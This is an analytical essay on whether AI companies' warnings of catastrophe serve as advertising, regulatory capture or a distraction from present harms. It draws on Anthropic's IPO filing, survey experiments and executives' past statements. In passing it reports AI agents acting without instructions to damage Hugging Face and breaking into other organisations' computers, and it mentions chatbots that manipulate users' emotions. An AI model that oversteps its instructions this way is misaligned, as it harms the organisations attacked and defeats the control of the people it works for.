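Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that any company selling shares on Wall Street has to disclose the risks to its business, so this disclosure may not be advertising, even though it looks like it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, says long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's lawyers had little choice but to include the risk of catastrophe, because its chief executive had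 spent years warning of it and Hubinger had just published his estimate of the chance of extinction. If the company had left it out, shareholders could have accused it of telling the public one thing and investors another.

The wording is also rather mild. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a passage saying that advanced AI could pose such risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", a failure Anthropic hopes to avoid. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" because it wants to sound as much like a normal business as it can. If executives believed that talk of extinction sold shares, they would probably have said more about it in a filing for investors.

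The founders' letter to shareholders fits the advertising argument better, because it presents the danger of AI as a measure of its power. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they wrote, "and anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." Anthropic also said of reliable and secure AI that "the market will reward it", which suggests another way warnings could increase revenue. A customer who believes AI is dangerous may pay extra for the supplier that seems most careful. But Anthropic admitted in the same document that the returns on its safety work were unclear.

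### What moved the price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and its seven founders sold about 980 million of them at $83 each, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion worth privately. That made it the largest listing in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If warnings of danger raise the share price, no one gains more than the founders who issue them. They sold more than 23 million shares for about $1.9 billion and kept roughly a tenth of the company. That stake is worth nearly $150 billion, so each 1% rise in the share price makes them about $1.5 billion richer.

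*Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) gives estimates of the company's value in the weeks before the sale, which help show what investors were reacting to.

| Date | Estimated value | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | The draft prospectus was circulating |
| Later in October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | Anthropic briefed investors on its finances |
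| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion | The Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% in a day |
| 18 November | About $1.5 trillion | Anthropic set the price, above its planned range |
| 19 November | About $1.8 trillion | First day of trading ended 17% up |

The two falls followed financial news. The warnings could have raised Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation, which came a few weeks after the industry's most alarming month. But so could the company's revenue, which grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Funds that track a share index buy regardless of warnings, and one research firm estimated that they would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

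The New Republic's evidence is that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after Amodei published his January essay. Investors rarely decide on such a sum that quickly, so the talks had probably begun before the essay appeared. Anthropic also issues warnings so often that one is likely to precede any funding round by a few weeks.

Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in the conservative outlet The Blaze, argues that Anthropic did not reach its $1.5 trillion valuation "simply by out-innovating its rivals" and accuses it of rigging the industry's rules. But Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law, so he would have to show that investors were paying for rules they expected, and he offers no evidence of that.

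There seems to be no direct evidence that a warning has ever raised an AI company's valuation or sales. The clearest market reaction was negative. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay. But this isn't a clean test, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed yet and investors may have been reacting to the proposed slowdown rather than to the danger.

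The limited evidence about customers suggests that they care more about the product than about warnings of danger. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. He blames models that people disliked and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI cited its commercial performance when it sought money from investors that October, telling them that growth had accelerated since Astra's launch and that annual revenue was on course to reach $70 billion.

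### The price of frightening people

Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave oven that will paralyse its owners and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The percentages come from Altman and Amodei. Smith says he would show the salesman out and call the FBI. He can think of two reasons why anyone would build something they thought so dangerous, and neither has to do with attracting customers. They may believe that someone else will build it if they don't, or that it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them.

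The microwave is a consumer product, though, and about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from businesses, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. A manager who buys Claude for a company's programmers doesn't need the public to like it. A pitch can appal most people who hear it and still persuade the few thousand who control large budgets.

But warnings of danger can also turn voters against AI, including those who never buy it. In an NBC poll in March, 57% of respondents said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Sanders wants a moratorium on data centres, which could disrupt the plans in Anthropic's draft prospectus to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. Voters have other reasons to oppose data centres, such as their electricity bills, so the warnings aren't the only cause of opposition. Still, an executive who only wanted to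 sell AI would be unlikely to give voters another reason.

Anthropic listed in its prospectus the risk that a serious accident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly in September, when Altman signalled that mounting safety risks would delay its listing. If fear reliably raised share prices, he would have had reason to list sooner.

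The best remaining version of the advertising argument is that warnings give one company an advantage over the others. When Anthropic warns of catastrophe, the whole industry faces hostile voters and stricter laws, but only Anthropic gets a reputation for honesty. It could therefore gain on its competitors even if the warnings made AI as a whole harder to sell. That would explain why Huang resents the alarm so much, although Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic anyway.

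## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Warnings of catastrophe could help AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm AI does now, even if the warnings don't lead to favorable laws or attract investors. This argument comes mostly from AI ethics researchers, civil society groups and writers on the left, who want stricter regulation of existing products and the companies that sell them. Sacks also thinks talk of extinction is exaggerated, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation.

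### Who makes the argument

Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for the 2022 study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from the pressing issues of the day. The argument became much more common in 2023, after the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that people should focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

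*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other examples of the distraction argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of an existential threat a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. An editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that futuristic predictions took attention from current problems. Meta later opposed SB 1047, so a company can benefit from dismissing talk of extinction as well as from encouraging it.

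An essay in Prospect from autumn 2026 lists present harms such as stolen creative work, an internet full of machine-made rubbish, data centres' heavy energy use, lost jobs, and the power this gives one industry. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who warns against designing regulations around "a future fantasy". Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. The essay treats it as odd that one junior researcher's resignation started a panic, when people who had called for oversight of existing AI for years got much less attention.

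Military use is probably the gravest of the present harms. Shoker, whose complaint about misplaced priorities was discussed earlier, describes OpenAI's changing policy on it in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* (February 2026). OpenAI had a ban on all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped it in 2024. By early 2026 it had accepted the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes", though it ruled out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker suspected that the word "direct" still allowed its models to be part of such a weapon. OpenAI kept the word in the principles it published that July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

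In a paper described in AI Now Institute's *Researchers Sound Alarm on Dual Use AI for Defense*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that fears of AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons dominate the debate while interest grows in using commercial models for surveillance and finding targets, uses that already endanger civilians. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that the AI arms race is weakening long-established engineering standards, under which many of these systems would be too unsafe for military use.

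Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accuses the technology world of imagining doomsdays while ignoring a real threat of one between nuclear powers. Nuclear war would be a catastrophe by anyone's definition, so these critics don't all think that small harms matter more than large ones. They object to giving priority to dangers that depend on machines nobody has built.

### Why companies might prefer distant dangers

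AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has made the most developed case that warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but reject superintelligence as the centre of the debate. They want governments to assess how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights, and they want the people affected to have a say.

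Loi and colleagues criticize, among other things, the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A 1% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Counting a trillion people who would then never be born adds 10 billion to that figure, making it larger than any present harm. Loi and colleagues reply that the 1% is an opinion, not an observed frequency, and that rights and dignity can't be included in the sum. They also think this arithmetic neglects slower routes to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

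These are good reasons not to set every priority by one calculation. But the case for AI safety laws doesn't depend on counting a trillion future people. A real 1% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive would justify a great deal of attention, so the critics also have to argue that the chance is much smaller.

Loi and colleagues also explain why executives might like to talk about extinction. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if AI escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Either way, the risk of extinction costs the company nothing in the near term. This argument was more convincing in September 2025, before the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models and Anthropic warned investors that an accident could bring sweeping regulation.

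Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, thinks AI executives have a new method, which is to talk about much larger future harm instead of casting doubt on current harm. In his view, this makes current harm look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He points out that even the nuclear industry never advertised its own catastrophes.

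Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from Europe. In 2021 a European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

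That sequence is some evidence that the warning caused the weakening, but it doesn't prove it. OpenAI began lobbying in Brussels in 2022, before the extinction statement, and played down the risks of GPT-3. An industry that tells regulators its product is not very dangerous is behaving much more like the cigarette makers than Kayser-Bril acknowledges in contrasting the two. He doesn't claim to have found a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

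### What the public worries about

Attention can mean the public's concern, lawmakers' time, or money and staff, and a warning could affect one without affecting the others. Public concern is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 different people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

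One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

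The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
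| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably have looked true by chance.

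Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study supports the distraction argument. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly as a replication, found a small rise instead. The third study's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2. Whichever headlines they had read, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

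This is decent evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants could give every harm the highest rating, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force a choice, but they used the ratings to test the distraction argument. The participants read five headlines once, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of slightly more such news, and they can't show how years of it affect the public or editors.

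In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites her result as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, which is more than the experiments show. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the effect on funding and regulators as an open question.

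Extinction may also be a poor subject for anyone trying to distract the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. But they wrote this ten months before Coxon's resignation, when a line about extinction prompted members of Congress to voice alarm within about a day.

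### What lawmakers spend their time on

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise is that these effects would distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

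They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do. They also accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but attribute this to money and power. They note that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing down risks. Kayser-Bril uses the same comparison to argue that AI executives are doing something new. Both points could be right, since executives who would have taken part in policy debates anyway can still choose what to talk about.

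They offer little evidence about what companies discuss. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. But a company that apologises after a public embarrassment may still prefer to discuss superintelligence when it meets a senator. Their better argument is that using superintelligence to distract from present harms would be risky, because frightened politicians might regulate the companies sooner.

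Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They concede that the 2023 summit in Britain concentrated on existential risk, but consider this normal for an international meeting, since climate summits also spend little time on habitat loss. They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. His affiliation is a reason to check their examples, which are accurate but limited.

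A critic could accept all of this and still believe that warnings draw some attention away from present harms. Lawmakers found time to pass laws on deepfakes, but they might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Their choice of harms also matters, because a law on deepfakes may fall mostly on the people who make and share them, while a law on copyright or biased hiring software would cost AI companies money. The veto of SB 1047 is also no longer a good guide to what legislators care about, since California and New York have both passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk since 2024.

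A better test would compare several years of hearings and news reports before and after the spring of 2023, and record how much time each harm received and who would have paid for the proposed remedy. Neither Leach's study of Senate hearings nor Birhane and colleagues' study of news articles makes that comparison.

A committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation and cyberattacks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still thought catastrophe was possible. The article argues that even discussions of immediate harms usually pay too little attention to poorer countries.

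The lack of federal laws on present harms has simpler explanations than distraction by warnings of catastrophe. Truthout, a left-wing news site that considers existential risk a false alarm, reports that the panic of 2026 produced little legislation of any kind. It attributes this to fear of losing to China and a belief that technology improves society if governments leave it alone. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, replied "I don't want to regulate anything" when asked about regulating AI. Less talk of extinction probably would not have changed his mind.

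### Where the money and the staff go

The figures seem to favour the critics more. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also say that one of its fellowships placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, shortly before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

But spending on one cause draws money from another only if the money would otherwise have gone there. Donors who took up AI because they feared extinction might have spent the $336 million on something else. Present harms have also continued to attract funding. In November 2023, after the spring's warnings, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to address them, although they set no timetable. A senator's office has room for only a few advisers, so one who focuses on extinction may take the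 place of one who focuses on present harms.

A trade-off between work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms is most likely where both depend on the same budget. Loi and colleagues give the example of chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, a present harm that researchers may neglect if existential risk takes up much of the funding for alignment. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a developer worried about current harm might spend money removing biased and toxic text from its training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless.

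Individual researchers don't divide as neatly as budgets between catastrophic risks and present harms. Alex Turner worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years and thinks AI companies should slow down. He resigned in July 2026 over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he had first persuaded more than 250 colleagues to support a petition. One resignation can't show what most safety researchers care about, but it shows that someone who fears extinction can also care about how armies use AI now.

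### Whether the same rules would help with both

People on both sides say that work on one kind of harm helps with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does today can make other existential risks worse. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* supports the critics with the same link, since attention to surveillance, disinformation and military misuse would also protect against distant dangers.

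If reducing present harms also reduces long-term risks, one might work only on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of this idea, which holds that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and greed, so correcting those would be enough. They reply that someone still has to study the worst scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligent machine.

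How much the remedies for present harms and catastrophic risks overlap depends on the rule. In 2024 former OpenAI employees complained to American regulators that the company's contracts kept staff from reporting safety risks. A ban on such contracts would protect both an engineer who reports that a model can help make a pathogen and one who reports that it leaks medical records. But the catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires would not show California whether an employer's software rejects disabled applicants. The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to put in either category, because OpenAI's agents did actual damage to a company by acting without instructions, as people who fear a loss of control had predicted.

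### Rare disasters and everyday liability

A company might welcome rules about catastrophe because they would cost it less than liability for everyday harms. Suppose one law would fine the company $1 billion for a mass-casualty accident, and the company puts the chance of such an accident at 0.1% a year. The fine would then cost it an average of $1 million a year. Another law would let people sue over false accusations, leaked data and unfair rejections, and 20,000 of them would win $5,000 each, for a total of $100 million. An executive who sincerely feared the accident could support the first law and oppose the second.

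OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 partly fits this claim. On 20 October it told Newsom that it supported mandatory shutdown controls and yearly independent audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that when California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models, the company called the lawsuit unfair. But most defendants say the same of lawsuits against them, and yearly audits cost money whether or not a disaster happens. OpenAI also says it would support legislation on the "highest-risk" military uses of AI, although in late November it was still unclear which uses it meant. The exemptions it sought in Brussels for education and employment are stronger evidence, because they concern products people already use.

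Anthropic's October draft bill also partly fits the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms, because it let a judge suspend a model only to prevent a catastrophe. But in November Amodei endorsed liability for carelessness, which could cover a wrongly rejected job applicant as well as a catastrophe, depending on how Congress defined harm. That would be an odd position for a company trying to use warnings of catastrophe to avoid paying for present harms. Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide how hard to fight for that liability once Congress starts writing a bill.

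## What the record shows about executives' motives

Whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings may affect how hard the company fights for a liability rule that would cost it money. Nobody can observe executives' beliefs directly, but there is a record of what they said before they had anything to sell and what they did when caution was expensive. Three hypotheses could explain that record.

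The cynical hypothesis is that executives think the danger is much smaller than they say and talk about it because doing so is profitable. The sincere hypothesis is that they believe the warnings and act on them even when this goes against their interests. The mixed hypothesis is that they believe in the danger, but their ideas about what to do, such as who should build the technology and which rules to pass, shift towards whatever suits their companies.

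Evidence rarely rules out sincerity, cynicism or a mixture of the two, but it can favour one. Suppose sincere executives are four times as likely as cynical ones to have warned about AI before they had AI companies. Someone who thought sincerity and cynicism equally probable should then put the chance of sincerity at 80% after finding such warnings. A mixture of belief and self-interest can explain almost anything after the fact, so we should credit that hypothesis only for its specific prediction that an executive's view of the danger stays the same while his preferred remedy changes with his company's fortunes.

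Not all of Anthropic's harshest critics think its warnings about AI are insincere. The investor Michael Burry seems to think so. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, quotes him calling the warnings self-serving "hype and puffery". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) complains that Amodei's outside auditors would come from institutions with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, but he might choose people he knows even if he were sincere. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most people who issue the warnings are "genuinely sincere", and calls Anthropic's version "commercially useful". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, similarly says the views are "very genuinely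 held" by companies that are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

### What they said before they had AI companies

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a long defence of the executives' sincerity. He considers it "clearly false" that the warnings are a plot to sell AI, distract the public or capture regulators. He argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

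The second argument is the easiest to check. In 2014, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", called it "our biggest existential threat" and leaned towards some regulatory oversight. He later agreed to donate $10 million to AI safety. Alexander writes that Musk had no business ventures in AI in 2014. This is nearly right, but Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it and in another AI startup, Vicarious, though he said he did so mainly to keep an eye on the technology.

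In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called for governments to regulate it. He already ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, so he had a stake in technology but no AI laboratory to protect. He also wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He therefore favoured rules that help some developers over others before he led one of them, and he presumably now counts OpenAI among the good guys. This record fits a mix of sincere concern and self-interest better than either motive alone.

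Alexander cites a 62-page record of a debate about AI strategy on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei took part with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence could kill everyone. Taking part doesn't show which side Amodei was on, and he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. But both dates are years before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

In 2017, Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be persuaded to cooperate. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that the laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. So the second step of Amodei's September plan, an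 agreement among companies, predates the essay by about nine years. He did work for an AI laboratory at the time, but its president apparently saw no commercial advantage in the idea.

The cynical hypothesis does not easily explain the record of any of the three men. Amodei could hardly have joined a debate in 2013 to protect a company he would start eight years later. A cynic would have to argue that the executives once believed the warnings, stopped believing them, and kept repeating them because they had become useful.

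### Whether people outside the companies agree

Alexander bases his claim about independent experts mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

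One question asked respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous round. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

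Alexander reports the figure accurately, but it doesn't quite support his claim. The researchers think staff of frontier companies were probably under-represented. That makes the survey better evidence about outsiders, but it can't show that outsiders worry as much as insiders do. The question also had no deadline and included outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered, whereas Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction alone, within a decade. A researcher could therefore answer 10% on the survey and still think Hubinger far too pessimistic.

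Answers to such questions also depend on how researchers ask them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 round, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In the 2024 round, respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2098. Since their forecasts differ by 56 years between two similar questions, respondents probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

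The low response rate is a bigger concern, since researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer a survey about it. If none of the people who didn't reply shared that worry, only about 4% of those invited would have put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. That assumption is far too extreme, but self-selection can have a large effect. At a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the researchers' 5% to who chose to attend. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, defends their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by pointing out that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what the 90% who didn't reply to the AI Impacts survey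 think.

Other surveys found considerable concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may read more about it.

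The best-known independent experts Alexander cites are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023. However, Hinton's warnings became more prominent after he left. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026), Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. Yann LeCun, who also shared the award, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried.

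Alexander should therefore have claimed that many independent experts are seriously concerned, not that they are "just as concerned". The weaker claim still helps defend the executives' motives, because if hardly anyone without a financial interest took the risk of extinction seriously, we would have more reason to suspect the people who profit from warning about it.

### Staff who gave up equity

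A person who leaves a company can lose a great deal by warning about it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon also probably gave up millions. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile column, says he had been at Anthropic for no more than four months, so he had probably not yet earned most of that equity, but he could have done so by staying and keeping quiet.

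Kokotajlo's and Coxon's sacrifices are strong evidence that they believed what they said, but weaker evidence about Altman and Amodei, who didn't leave. However, the two former employees worked with people who build these models, and Coxon said those people shared his fear. He also accused both companies of playing down the power of what they were building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A former employee who wanted to embarrass the companies could have accused them of exaggerating instead.

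### Most technology executives play the danger down

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely asked why, if fear of extinction helps technology companies, so few of their leaders encourage it. He found that, among the heads of the largest firms, only Musk had explicitly said AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

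This is good evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the danger, but weaker evidence against the capture claim, which concerns a few companies whose main product is a frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, and Meta was giving its models away, so neither would gain much from rules that protect Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon are a better test, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and both would profit if their partners' competitors disappeared. But they also sell computing power to those competitors, which may be why they didn't join in.

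Lovely also noticed that the executives who did warn of extinction became more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction at all. The next month Amodei published a long essay about how good AI could make the world. Lovely attributed the change partly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If he was right, the executives thought talk of extinction was bad for business, which is hard to reconcile with the cynical hypothesis. In 2026 the warnings grew louder again just as Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, which fits the cynical hypothesis better. But AI agents also began to break into other organisations' computers that year, which could also explain the warnings.

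### Altman's change of mind

Altman has changed his position on AI regulation more than once. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. In October 2026 OpenAI supported shutdown controls and yearly audits, two of the requirements it had opposed in SB 1047.

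The capture claim doesn't predict the 2025 reversal well. OpenAI was a much larger incumbent than in 2023 and would have had more to gain from a licence that kept newcomers out. The biggest change was in Washington, where Trump had replaced a president willing to regulate AI. The hypothesis that Altman was sincere doesn't predict the reversal well either, since AI was more capable in 2025 and his original reason for wanting a licence was stronger. He may honestly have decided that losing to China was the greater danger, but more likely his view of what safety required changed with what the government would accept.

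Another cynical reading is that Altman tells each audience what it wants to hear. People who worked with him have doubted his honesty. According to the newsletter post *AI 141: Give Us the Money*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that the board tried to remove Altman in 2023 mainly because of his dishonesty and management style, not a disagreement about safety. Sutskever's account is one side of a bitter dispute, but it is a reason to give Altman's statements less weight than his company's actions.

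### Anthropic's weaker promise

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without such a lead has more to lose by pausing, so Anthropic gave up the promise in the cases where keeping it would hurt its business most.

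Amodei gives reasons other than profit for developing AI. He argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, that less careful developers would take Anthropic's place if it stopped alone, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

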